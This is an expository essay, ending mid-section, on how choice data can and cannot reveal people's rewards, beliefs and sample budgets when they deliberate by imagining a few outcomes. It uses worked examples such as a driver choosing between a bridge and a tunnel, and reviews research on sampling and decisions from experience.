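# Recovering rewards from the choices of people who deliberate with few samples

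## Choosing by drawing a few samples, and what it means to identify a reward

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people value from what they choose. This is harder because people don't make the same choice every time. For example, a driver who goes to the airport every week can cross the river by a bridge or a tunnel. Over a year, she takes the bridge on about seven trips in ten and the tunnel on the rest, though she learns nothing new about either road.

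One explanation is that she barely prefers the bridge. She knows how both roads behave and finds them nearly equal, so a passing mood is enough to tip her choice. But she might also clearly prefer the bridge and not think about it for long. At the turn-off she imagines one way the traffic could be that morning and takes whichever road does better in that scene. If the bridge does better in 70% of the scenes she imagines, she will take it on 70% of her trips. An observer who knows only how often she takes each road cannot tell which explanation is right.

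The tally depends on three unknowns: her rewards, her beliefs and her sample budget. Her rewards are the values she places on outcomes, such as arriving early or missing a flight (economists say "utility"). Her beliefs are the probability distribution over outcomes from which she draws the scenes she imagines. A sample is one outcome that she imagines or remembers to compare the roads, and her sample budget, k, is the number of samples she draws before choosing. A few-sample deliberator is someone who chooses after drawing a few samples, often one to five. The tally gives only a choice rate, the share of repeated presentations on which she picks an option.

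A sampler also needs a rule for stopping. Under the fixed-budget rule, she fixes k in advance, adds up how each road does across her k samples, and takes the road with the higher total. Under the threshold rule, she keeps imagining mornings until one road leads by a set margin, T, so easy choices end quickly and close ones take longer. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) analyses both rules and uses the airport trip as its example. Suppose each sample favours one road or the other, and 70% of samples favour the bridge. She then chooses the bridge 70% of the time with one sample, 78% with three and 84% with five. A threshold of two also gives 84%, but needs only three or four samples on average, because she stops whenever the first two agree. Longer thought therefore makes her choices more consistent even though what she wants hasn't changed.

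### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it, either exactly or up to a transformation we can specify. Rewards can usually be identified only up to a transformation. Suppose a man likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and finds tea for certain exactly as good as a coin flip between coffee and water. If he chooses by average reward, the reward for tea must be halfway between the other two. If we set water at 0, his rewards for water, tea and coffee could be 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 10 and 20, and he would make the same choices in every case. His rewards are therefore identifiable only up to scale and the choice of zero. The same is true of someone who follows the fixed-budget rule, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which option leads on a handful of samples.

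Two explanations are observationally equivalent for a given kind of data when they predict the same data of that kind. Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of items such as a diamond ring several times. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, but different people's average guesses varied about as much as real prices. People may have remembered and reused the prices they first thought of, or each person may have held a narrow, idiosyncratic belief about what rings cost. Vul and colleagues concede that the price guesses fit both explanations equally well.

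Other data can help distinguish between these explanations. Two guesses by the same person resemble each other less when more time passes between them and when the person has a smaller working memory, as one would expect if people remember and reuse old samples. A fixed, peculiar belief about rings would not fade over a few weeks or depend on working memory. Vul and colleagues conclude that reuse of samples probably plays the larger part.

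### Why anyone thinks people draw so few

In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total, given that it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers came close to those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows the true distribution of baking times and updates it correctly on the 45 minutes. Statisticians call the updated distribution the posterior.

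Besides the median, Vul and colleagues point to the spread of the answers, which followed the same proportions as the posterior. Where the posterior made a long baking time fairly unlikely, correspondingly few people gave one. The exception was life spans, for which people's guesses were tighter than the posterior. If every participant had consulted the whole posterior, they would all have given roughly the same answer, with a little error. On the whole, the answers look instead as if each participant had called one or a few baking times to mind and reported accordingly. Response patterns in category-learning experiments suggest the same thing.

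Variation in guesses across people is weak evidence about how any one person thinks, because people may differ in what they know about cakes. Repeated guesses from the same person are better evidence. When researchers asked one person the same factual question more than once, the errors were at least partly independent, as they would be if the person drew a new sample each time. This is hard to explain if the person computes the best answer from a complete and stable belief.

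Vul and colleagues restrict their claim to decisions about what is likely to be true. People who make graded judgments, such as how similar two things are, seem to draw many more samples or use the whole distribution, and performance on simple sensory and motor tasks is often close to ideal.

### What another sample is worth

Vul and colleagues argue that drawing very few samples can be the best policy available, so people who do it aren't necessarily being lazy. The argument is simple enough to work through by hand.

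Suppose one of two options is correct, and the person's beliefs give the likelier one probability p, so each sample favours it with probability p. When p is close to 0.5, sampling is of little use, because even someone who always chose the likelier option would be right only about half the time. When p is close to 1, a single sample almost always favours the likelier option. Extra samples therefore help mainly in between, around p = 0.7.

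The person does not know p before starting, so Vul and colleagues average over all values of p, treating them as equally likely. They then charge for time. Each decision takes one action plus k samples, and the price of a sample depends on a single number: how many times longer an action takes than a sample. Dividing the average reward per decision by the time per decision gives the reward per unit time, which a sensible person would want to maximise over a long run of choices. With a payoff of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and with one action as the unit of time, the arithmetic comes out like this:

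| Samples per decision | Share correct | Reward per decision | Reward per unit time, action = 5 samples | Action = 20 samples | Action = 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 72.7% | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Perfect knowledge of p would yield 75% correct. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over chance, and all later samples together can add only about eight percentage points. One sample is best when an action takes five times as long as a sample, three are best at twenty times, and nine are best at a hundred times. One and three samples give equal returns at a ratio of nine, so the best number changes there. Vul and colleagues, who computed the optimum over a spaced range of ratios, report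 that one sample is best below ten.

Thinking is even less worthwhile when mistakes carry no penalty. If a person has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct answer earns a dollar, guessing earns about $50. Spending one more second per decision on a sample leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even someone who never made a mistake would earn no more than $50.

The fixed-budget rule is wasteful, because someone who planned on five samples and has seen the first three favour the bridge gains nothing from the last two. Vul and colleagues therefore also calculated the best margin for the threshold rule, and the average number of samples was nearly the same as under the best fixed budget. The result also held for choices among as many as 32 options, although there the best budget rises faster as samples take less time.

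The conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of action time to sample time. Vul and colleagues find a value near ten reasonable because a laboratory trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They also count only the time that sampling takes. Including any effort it requires would lower the best number of samples further, which would strengthen their conclusion.

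The assumption about payoffs is more worrying, at least for anyone who wants to recover rewards. The calculation treats each choice as either correct or incorrect and all errors as equally bad, but real outcomes differ in size. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where one chamber in six holds a bullet. A player who imagines three spins of the drum will fail to imagine the bullet 58% of the time, and will then see no danger in playing. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately over-sample high-stakes outcomes to avoid such errors. That could well save the player's life, but the samples would no longer be proportional to the player's beliefs, which would make it harder for an observer to infer the player's rewards.

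### Is a two-sample decision Bayesian?

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) had already interpreted the cake data in a way much less flattering to people. They asked how little a person would need to know to produce the published results. Their simulated participant recalls two examples, such as two cakes. It discards any that baked for less time than the current cake has already been in the oven, then reports the shortest remaining baking time. If neither example remains, it guesses 30% above the current time.

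This crude procedure fitted the median human answers better than the full Bayesian model in six of the eight domains that Griffiths and Tenenbaum had studied. It did badly on life spans, where it predicted that a 96-year-old would live to almost 125, but a smaller guessing factor fixed this. It also did not produce more variation than the human data contained. On this view, the match to real-world statistics comes from averaging across people. If more than a hundred people each guess from memories of two cakes, the average of their guesses will reflect the real distribution of baking times even though none of them knows it.

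Mozer and colleagues add that they would have seen no deep conflict with the Bayesian account if fitting the data had required twenty samples per person. Because it required only two, they judge the accounts "qualitatively distinct".

Vul and colleagues reply by weighing the quality of a decision against the time spent sampling. Two samples give a very poor estimate of a probability distribution, but the person at the turn-off only needs to make a decision, and a decision based on one or two samples is nearly as good as one based on the whole posterior. It may be better once the time spent sampling is counted. A Bayesian who had to account for the time and effort of computation would also decide from a few samples.

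I think it is fair to say that this reply succeeds against one version of the objection and leaves another standing.

 

It answers the charge that few-sample choice is irrational, but it does less to show that the samples come from a rich store of knowledge. If a survey asks only once, a participant who knows all about cakes and draws two samples will give the same answers as one who has only ever noticed two cakes. Studies of repeated guessing offer some evidence for the richer store, because someone with only two cakes in memory should keep returning to them, whereas people's guesses drift apart over time. For recovering rewards, the source of the samples matters more than the label "Bayesian". If the driver has a distorted picture of the tunnel, an observer who assumes her picture is accurate will misread her choices as a dislike of tunnels.

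### Counting samples

Newer work leaves little doubt that the same person's choices vary. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review studies in which people faced the same pair of options twice. When the options had similar expected values, people reversed their choice about 25% of the time. If everyone picked their favourite at the same rate, that rate would be about 85%. Some of the reversals reflect a steady drift towards safer options, but more than 14% of repeated responses were still inconsistent in an analysis that allowed for the drift.

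Sanborn and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the mental computation itself, and they propose sampling as its source. But one of their findings is hard to reconcile with the simplest sampling model. Suppose one gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and another offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first dominates the second because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. In choices of this type, people are inconsistent only about 2% to 5% of the time. Yet a person who imagined one outcome from each gamble independently, and tossed a coin when they tied, would take the better gamble just 51% of the time. So people must either notice dominance directly or sample something other than outcomes. Sanborn and colleagues discuss both kinds of model, including some in which a person samples a way of valuing money for each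 choice.

The best estimates of how many samples people draw come from judgments of probability. Suppose someone judges the chance of rain by recalling similar days and counting the wet ones. If half of such days are wet, repeated judgments will have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points when each is based on ten recalled days, but only 5 when each is based on a hundred. The number of days recalled can therefore be estimated from how much the judgments vary. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used this method in *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?*, after checking on simulated data that it returned the correct sample size. Under both models they tried, they estimated fewer than ten instances per judgment.

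The number of samples people draw probably differs from topic to topic. *Mental Sampling in Social Judgment* (Li and Powell, 2025) found that people's predictions of their own everyday behaviour varied less than their predictions of an acquaintance's, which suggests that they could draw more samples about themselves. But the time they had spent with the acquaintance was only weakly related to how much their estimates varied. We would expect a stronger relationship if samples were simply memories.

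Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, tried to observe the samples. Participants saw a riskier gamble beside a safer one and spent two minutes typing imagined outcomes, about 25 for each gamble, before choosing. Adding these outcomes to the stated odds raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 67% to 72% in one experiment and from 78% to 80% in the other. The gains are small, but they suggest that the typed outcomes are related to whatever drives the choice.

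The first outcome people typed followed the stated probabilities, but over the full two minutes they listed too many rare outcomes and too few common ones. In the second experiment, participants chose between gambles before and after listing outcomes, and they took the riskier gamble more often afterwards. No control group chose twice without listing outcomes, though an older dataset with the same gambles shows no such shift. People in that older study took around ten seconds per decision, and Spicer and colleagues suggest that ordinary choices may rest on only a few initial samples. None of these studies counted the samples behind an unprompted choice, so "one to five" remains a modelling assumption with reasonable support.

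### What the driver would choose with more thought

The two explanations of the airport trips lead to different predictions about what the driver would do if she had more time, or a friend to go through the traffic records with her. If she barely prefers the bridge, she will go on alternating, and she would lose little if it closed. If she clearly prefers it but draws only one sample each morning, more thought would lead her to choose it nearly every time, and closing it would be a real loss to her. Anyone who wants to advise her or choose for her has to know which explanation is right. The second prediction also assumes that her later samples would resemble her earlier ones, which the two-minute lists give some reason to doubt. If long reflection keeps bringing to mind rare disasters on the bridge, she may end up choosing the tunnel.

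## Working out which rewards and sample budgets predict the same choices

To find out what a choice rate does not determine, an observer can write down the rule a person follows and look for parameters that can change together without changing the predicted rate. Suppose the driver's neighbour takes the bridge on 78.4% of his trips to the airport (a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), and the observer has recorded enough trips to know this rate exactly.

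### Counting wins

Let p be the probability that one imagined morning favours the bridge. If every morning has a right road and a wrong road, and all mistakes are equally bad, adding up rewards over the samples amounts to counting which road wins more of them. Vul and colleagues therefore treat a budget of k samples like k flips of a bent coin. For odd k, the neighbour takes the bridge with probability

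P(bridge) = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

Each term is the probability that exactly j of the k samples favour the bridge, and C(k, j) is the number of orders in which that can happen. With one sample, the formula reduces to p. With three, it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), because either all three samples favour the bridge or exactly two do, and the remaining one can be any of the three. If p = 0.70, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

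So the neighbour's tally fits equally well whether he draws one sample that favours the bridge with probability 0.784, three that each favour it with probability 0.70, or five that each favour it with probability of about 0.66.

Recording his choices between other pairs of roads does not help by itself, because each new pair adds an unknown p along with a new choice rate. For any odd k, the predicted choice rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p does, so exactly one p matches each choice rate. An observer who lets each pair have its own p can therefore fit any table of choice rates with any odd budget.

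Some budgets would remain indistinguishable even if the observer knew p. Suppose the neighbour draws four samples and tosses a coin if they tie. The fourth sample matters only if it turns a two-to-one lead into a tie, and on average the bridge gains as many trips this way as it loses. Four samples therefore give the same choice rate as three for every p, and two give the same rate as one. Vul and colleagues consider only odd budgets for this reason.

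A person who stops as soon as either option has won a set number of samples can make the same choices as someone who always takes a fixed number. For example, someone who stops at three wins always makes the choice he would have made after five samples, just as a best-of-five series has the same winner whether or not the teams play the remaining games. Choices alone cannot distinguish the two procedures, although stopping at three wins usually takes less time.

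### Averaging amounts

Counting wins ignores how much better one road is on a given morning. Suppose instead that the neighbour averages the minutes he would save. Let Δ be the bridge's average advantage in reward, and let σ be the standard deviation of that advantage from one imagined morning to the next. If the advantage follows a normal distribution, the average of k independent samples is also normal, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√k. He takes the bridge when this average is above zero, so

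P(bridge) = Φ(√k · Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Busemeyer (1985), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, derived essentially this relationship for people who recall a fixed number of past payoffs, average them and compare the average with a sure amount.

A choice rate of 78.4% requires √k · Δ/σ to be about 0.786. The table below assumes that the neighbour values each minute equally and that the bridge's advantage has a standard deviation of ten minutes. Both columns are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published study.

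| Samples per choice | Chance that one sample favours the bridge, if he counts wins | Average minutes saved by the bridge, if he averages amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.784 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.663 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.625 | 2.6 |

Because k appears under a square root, doubling Δ has the same effect on choices as quadrupling k. If the city closed the bridge, the neighbour would lose about eight minutes per trip assuming they draw one sample before choosing, but less than three assuming they draw nine.

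Fixing the unit in which we measure reward doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a change of unit rescales Δ and σ together. The budget trades off against the ratio Δ/σ, which has no units. This ratio compares the bridge's average advantage with how much that advantage varies, and we want to know it about him.

Busemeyer tested the role of σ directly. Over 15 sessions each, six people chose between a sure payoff of −3, 0 or +3 cents and an uncertain payoff that averaged zero. The uncertain payoff had a standard deviation of 5 cents on some trials and 50 cents on others. If people average a few remembered payoffs, the wider spread should move their choices towards 50–50, making the uncertain option less popular against a sure loss and more popular against a sure gain.

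All six people showed this crossover. A model that gives each option one fixed reward cannot produce it, because the wide-spread option would have to be worth both less and more than the narrow one. By the formula, someone who recalls a single payoff should prefer the uncertain option to a sure loss of 3 cents about 73% of the time with the narrow spread, but only 52% of the time with the wide one. An observer who ignored σ would conclude that the uncertain option's advantage was about ten times larger with the narrow spread, although it averages 3 cents in both cases.

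The formula predicted the effect of time limits less well. Longer deadlines should allow more recall and so make choices more accurate, but accuracy rose only for the narrow spread and fell for the wide one.

### The threshold rule gives a logistic curve

Suppose the neighbour follows the threshold rule with a margin of T = 2, and his samples favour the bridge, the tunnel, the bridge and the bridge, in that order. He then stops sampling and takes the bridge. With the mirror-image sequence of tunnel, bridge, tunnel, tunnel, he would have taken the tunnel. The first sequence has probability p³(1 − p) and the second p(1 − p)³, so the first is p²/(1 − p)² times as likely.

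Every sequence that ends at the bridge has a mirror image like this, and the ratio is the same for all of them, because the winning road always finishes exactly two samples ahead. For any margin T, the odds of taking the bridge are therefore (p/(1 − p))^T, which gives the formula that Vul and colleagues use:

P(bridge) = p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T).

The log-odds of choosing the bridge equal the margin T times the log-odds of p, the probability that a single sample favours it. A choice rate determines only this product, so a rate of 78.4% fits T = 1 with p = 0.784, T = 2 with p = 0.656 and T = 3 with p = 0.606.

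Most researchers who infer rewards from choices do not model samples at all. They use a logistic choice rule, which for two options A and B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/τ)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and τ is the "temperature". At a high temperature the person chooses almost at random, and at a low one he nearly always takes the better option. This rule also goes by the names softmax, Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry.

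Under the logistic rule, the log-odds of choosing A equal the reward difference divided by the temperature. The threshold rule therefore makes the same predictions if the log-odds of a single sample are proportional to the reward difference. The constant of proportionality, c, measures how reliably one sample reflects the difference in reward, and 1/τ = cT. A low temperature could mean either that the person demands a large margin before choosing or that each sample is very informative.

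The choices of a person who averages k normal samples also look logistic, with a temperature of about σ/(1.7√k), because the normal and logistic curves nearly coincide once we stretch one of them by a factor of 1.7. Quadrupling his sample budget or halving the spread σ of his samples halves this temperature.

The temperature is easier to interpret when the experimenter controls p. In "probability matching" experiments, people repeatedly guess which of two levers will pay, and the experimenter sets how often each one does. Vul and colleagues divide the log-odds of a participant's choices by the log-odds of the payoffs, which gives T under the threshold rule. Someone who picks the 70% lever on 70% of trials has a margin of one, and someone who picks it more often has a larger margin. Across 25 such studies, the estimates were higher where more money was at stake, so a person's budget may change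 from one decision to the next.

### Fixing the scale by convention

Outside such experiments, researchers usually know neither the rewards nor the temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring players' payoffs from how they play competitive games, points out that a very rational player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a very irrational player in a high-stakes game. Multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same number doesn't change the behavior an observer sees. An analyst who assumes the wrong temperature will therefore recover payoffs on the wrong scale.

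Knowing how long a person deliberated does not necessarily show which combination of rewards and sample budget produced his choices. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) studies a logistic rule in which the noise can change as the person deliberates. If his choice rates stay the same however long he takes, the data do not determine the noise level.

Researchers deal with the ambiguity by choosing a scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on tailoring AI models to individual users from their pairwise choices, describes each user by weights on several features of a response and requires the weights to add up to one. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Once the scale is fixed, enough choices between suitable options determine both the relative rewards and the temperature.

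Not all data are suitable. If the longer response is always more polite by the same proportion, no number of choices will show how much a person values length and how much he values politeness. Choices at either extreme of randomness are uninformative too. Helzner notes that a person who chooses entirely at random reveals nothing about his rewards, and that for someone who always picks the better option, lower temperatures always fit better, so only the analyst's prior assumptions keep the estimate finite.

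These conventions are sensible, but the temperature still does not measure how long someone thinks. Suppose one user draws four samples per comparison and another draws one, but the second user's samples vary half as much. Their choices will be identical, and a model with a fixed scale will assign both the same temperature, even though the first user draws four times as many samples.

The observer will also have trouble telling which stopping rule a person follows. Ratcliff and Smith (2004), in *A Comparison of Sequential Sampling Models for Two-Choice Reaction Time*, used data from three experiments to fit four models of how people accumulate evidence. The data included full distributions of response times as well as accuracy, yet the models made substantially similar predictions, although some experimental conditions did separate them.

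### What several pairs of options add

So far each pair of options has had its own unknowns. The observer can learn more by assuming that something stays the same from pair to pair.

Suppose the neighbour averages amounts, and takes the bridge over the tunnel on 69% of trips and the bridge over a ferry on 84%. On the normal curve, these rates correspond to values of √k · Δ/σ of 0.5 and 1.0. If k and σ are the same for both pairs, the bridge's advantage over the ferry must be twice its advantage over the tunnel. The observer can infer this without knowing k, because k cancels out of the ratio. The same method works for the threshold rule if we use the ratio of log-odds, since a constant margin T also cancels.

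But now suppose the neighbour rarely takes the ferry and thinks harder when it is one of the options. If he draws four samples for that comparison and only one for the bridge and tunnel, the two advantages are equal. If he draws nine, the ferry is the smaller step down from the bridge, which makes it better than the tunnel. The observer who assumed a constant budget would have ranked them the wrong way round. (These figures, too, are calculated here.)

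Asking the neighbour to choose directly between the ferry and the tunnel would expose the mistake. If his budget is constant, he should take the tunnel on 69% of those trips. If he instead drew nine samples for the bridge and ferry, he will choose the ferry more than half the time. Three overlapping pairs can therefore test whether the budget is constant, which a single pair cannot do.

Choice rates still have some structure if the budget varies. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study models in which the choice rate depends on the difference in reward divided by a "distance" between the two options. Their distance represents how different the options are, but it has the same place in their formula as σ/√k has in ours. They prove that these models have a single testable implication, which they call moderate transitivity. Roughly, if a person usually chooses A over B and B over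 C, he must choose A over C at least as often as he makes the less frequent of those two choices. If the budget and spread were constant, he would have to choose A over C at least as often as he makes the more frequent one.

The neighbour could break even the weaker condition. Suppose he draws nine samples for each of two close choices and takes the better road 88% of the time in both. He then compares the best road with the worst, finds the choice obvious and draws only one sample. He takes the better road only 79% of the time, although its advantage is twice as large. The distance in these models has to obey the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do, and it may not if the sample budget changes this much between choices.

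Applied work often has to rely on assumptions to avoid this problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from the probabilities that language models give to different options, assumes that a single scale converts utility into choice probability in every prompt, because utility gaps would not be comparable otherwise. Helzner repeats a warning from the economist Nathaniel Wilcox that sensitivity estimates are not comparable across contexts unless researchers first put the rewards in each context on a common range. Helzner meets this condition by using the same set of outcomes in every problem of an experiment, and declines to compare estimates between experiments with different outcomes.

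The assumption about noise can determine a study's findings. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites an analysis by Buschena and Zilberman of choices between risky options. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when the analysts assumed that all choices were equally noisy, but gave no reason to abandon the theory when they let the noise differ between choices.

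### Reading the budget off the shape of the curve

Suppose the city charges a toll on the bridge and changes it each month. If the observer knows how many minutes a dollar is worth to the neighbour, she can plot his choice rate against known changes in Δ. Different budgets might produce curves of different shapes, and she could then estimate k without knowing p in advance. Econometricians call this identification from functional form.

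If the neighbour averages normally distributed samples, we can't infer his sample budget k from the shape of his choice curve. The curve is a cumulative normal for every k, and k changes only its steepness, which σ also changes.

If he counts wins, the shape of the curve depends only slightly on k. A majority of his samples favour the bridge exactly when their median favours it, and the median of a few normally distributed values is very nearly normal. With three or five samples, the best-fitting normal curve stays within a tenth of a percentage point of the true one everywhere, so the observer would need millions of choices to detect the difference. No source gives these comparisons; they come from calculating the curves and adjusting the steepness to minimise the largest gap.

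Sample budgets are easier to tell apart if the sampled advantages follow a logistic distribution, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal. The three-sample curve then differs from a one-sample curve by up to about 0.4 percentage points after the same adjustment, and the five-sample curve by up to about 0.6. An experimenter could detect gaps of that size with tens of thousands of choices.

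But she would have to know that the distribution was logistic. Normal and logistic curves differ by up to about one percentage point, which is more than the difference she is trying to measure. Suppose the neighbour draws one sample from a normal distribution and she assumes a logistic one. The median of many logistic samples is close to normally distributed, so a very large budget would fit his choices best, and she would conclude that he imagines hundreds of mornings when he imagines only one.

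In practice, then, we cannot infer the budget from the shape of the choice curve. Helzner gives another example of this gap between theory and practice. In a simulation study, adding gambles with stated odds made people's utilities identifiable in principle, but with the total number of choices held fixed, it narrowed the range of plausible values by less than 1%.

### When even the direction is uncertain

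All the calculations with amounts have assumed that the sampled advantages are symmetric around their average. Under that assumption, a choice rate above 50% at least shows which option is better on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a result, well known to specialists, that a choice rate above 50% does not show this if nothing is assumed about the noise.

They illustrate it with a choice between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The person's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, and he picks the gamble 40% of the time. An observer who assumes symmetric noise will infer that he values the sure payment more. But he sometimes likes the gamble a great deal, so its average utility is slightly higher than that of the sure payment.

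The same thing can happen to the driver who takes the bridge on 70% of her trips. Suppose the bridge is two minutes faster than the tunnel on 70% of mornings, but on the other 30% an accident there makes it ten minutes slower. On average, the bridge is 1.6 minutes slower. If she imagines one morning before each trip, she will still take the bridge 70% of the time.

With three samples, the driver adds up the minutes, and one imagined accident outweighs two good mornings. She therefore takes the bridge only when all three samples are good, which happens 34% of the time. With five samples, this falls to 17%. A driver who only counted which road won more samples would instead take the bridge more often as she drew more samples. An observer who sees only the original 70% can't tell which kind of driver this is, and so can't say whether the bridge or the tunnel is better for her.

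## Separating beliefs from rewards when outcomes are sampled

A rare, large payoff can mislead an observer even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose a woman can choose between £5 for certain and a 10% chance of £100. She believes the stated odds and values every pound equally, so the gamble is worth £10 to her, twice the sure payment. If she multiplied the prize by its probability, she would take the gamble every time.

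Suppose a woman can take £5 or a gamble with a 10% chance of winning £100, and she decides by imagining how the gamble might turn out. With one sample, she imagines winning 10% of the time and takes the gamble. The other 90% of the time, she imagines getting nothing and takes the £5. Raising the prize to a million pounds would not change this, because she would still imagine winning only one time in ten. With five samples, she takes the gamble if she imagines at least one win, because a single £100 win averages £20 over five samples. The chance of at least one win in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, so she takes the gamble 41% of the time. With ten samples, she takes it 65% of the time.

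When samples are symmetric around their average, taking only a few pushes choices towards 50–50, but people still choose the better option more often. Here, taking six or fewer reverses the apparent preference, and she picks the £5 more often than a gamble worth twice as much to her. Taking more samples doesn't always help. With 19, a single imagined win brings the gamble's average above £5, so she takes the gamble 86% of the time. With 21, one win averages only £4.76, so she needs two, and the rate drops to 64% before climbing unevenly towards 100%.

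An observer who sees a rate of 41% and doesn't know about sampling will probably conclude, wrongly, that she dislikes risk. If the reward from a sum of money is that sum raised to some power, any power below 0.77 makes the sure £5 the better option. Or he may conclude, also wrongly, that she distrusts the odds, because the £5 would also be better if she believed her chance of winning was below 5%.

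Even if he knows that she samples, he cannot infer her belief from her choice rate without knowing how many samples she draws. If one imagined win is enough for her to choose the option, her choice rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of winning that she believes in and k is the number of samples. A rate of 41% fits five samples and a belief of 10%, ten samples and a belief of 5.1%, or one sample and a belief of 41%.

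If the payoffs are losses instead, she must either lose £5 for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing £100. With one sample, she fails to imagine the £100 loss 90% of the time, and in those cases she gambles. She will look risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, even though every pound gained or lost is worth the same to her.

### Watching people draw their samples

Psychologists can solve part of this problem by having people sample on a screen, where the experimenter can record every draw. A participant sees two unlabelled boxes, and each click on a box shows one payoff drawn from it at random. He clicks as often as he likes, for free, and then chooses one box to play for real money. Researchers call these choices decisions from experience, as opposed to decisions from description, in which participants read the payoffs and their probabilities.

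In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues ran both versions of six problems. One, close to the gamble above, offered a choice between a 10% chance of 32 points and 3 points for certain. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig report in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that 48% of those who read the odds took the gamble, but only 20% of those who clicked. When the gains were replaced with losses, 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who clicked took the risk. Those who clicked behaved as if they gave rare events too little weight.

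Small samples explain much of this. According to Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, people typically draw about seven times from each box. Someone who clicks seven times on the risky box has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. If he never sees it, he compares a box that has paid nothing with a box that has always paid 3. This apparent gap of 3 points is 15 times the true difference in average payoff, which is 0.2. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people stop early partly because small samples exaggerate differences and so make choosing easier.

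The frequencies people see are right on average, but each person chooses based on his own draws. If an event has a 10% chance and each person takes ten draws, 35% of people never see it and only 26% see it more than once. The average is still right because some people see the event several times, which makes up for those who never see it.

"Underweighting rare events" could therefore describe the draws, a mistaken belief or a preference. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, tried to separate these possibilities. They obtained the raw data from the 2004 experiment and applied prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. When they used the true odds, the theory correctly predicted only 27% of the clickers' choices. When they used the frequencies each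 person had seen, it correctly predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% for people who read the odds.

Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the probabilities. Their estimates closely followed the frequencies they had observed, with a median correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of six percentage points. So the students had mostly registered the outcomes they saw accurately, but those outcomes were an unrepresentative sample.

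These results support the sampling-error explanation better than they support prospect theory. If a participant never draws the 32, almost any theory predicts that he will take the sure 3, including the theory that he averages his draws. Fox and Hadar also used one set of published parameters for everybody, and about a third of the choices went against the predictions.

Wulff and colleagues later pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between description and experience averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, and much smaller when both were risky. The median number of draws was 20 across both boxes, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never came up. Wulff and colleagues name small samples as the largest cause of the gap, but find that some of it persists even with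 almost no sampling error.

Researchers agree less about what remains. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, attribute much of the gap to unequal knowledge of which outcomes are possible and which are certain. Someone who reads a description knows that the 32 exists, while someone who has clicked on a box and seen seven 3s in a row can't be sure that it never pays anything else. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, find that the gap reverses when they control for sampling biases. An observer can reasonably use the frequencies a person saw as a first estimate of that person's beliefs, but shouldn't assume that the person weights outcomes in exact proportion to those frequencies when choosing.

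The observer also has to consider why the person stopped sampling. Suppose a participant stops as soon as he sees a 32, or after seven draws if none appears. He still misses it 48% of the time. Yet the average share of 32s in his samples is 22%, more than twice the true figure, because when a 32 appears early he stops, and it makes up a large part of a small sample. Stopping this way can also look like forgetfulness. In the pooled data, recent draws had extra influence on choices only where participants decided for themselves when to stop. We would expect this if people stop when a draw decides their choice, even if they remember all the earlier ones.

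A participant may also click seven times and then choose based on the two or three draws he remembers, in which case the experimenter knows what evidence he saw but not which samples he used. The lists of imagined outcomes that Spicer and colleagues collected are closer to the samples themselves, but participants took more risks after writing them than before.

### When extreme outcomes come to mind more often

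The calculations so far assume that a person imagines each outcome as often as she believes it occurs. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that someone with little time to think should not sample this way.

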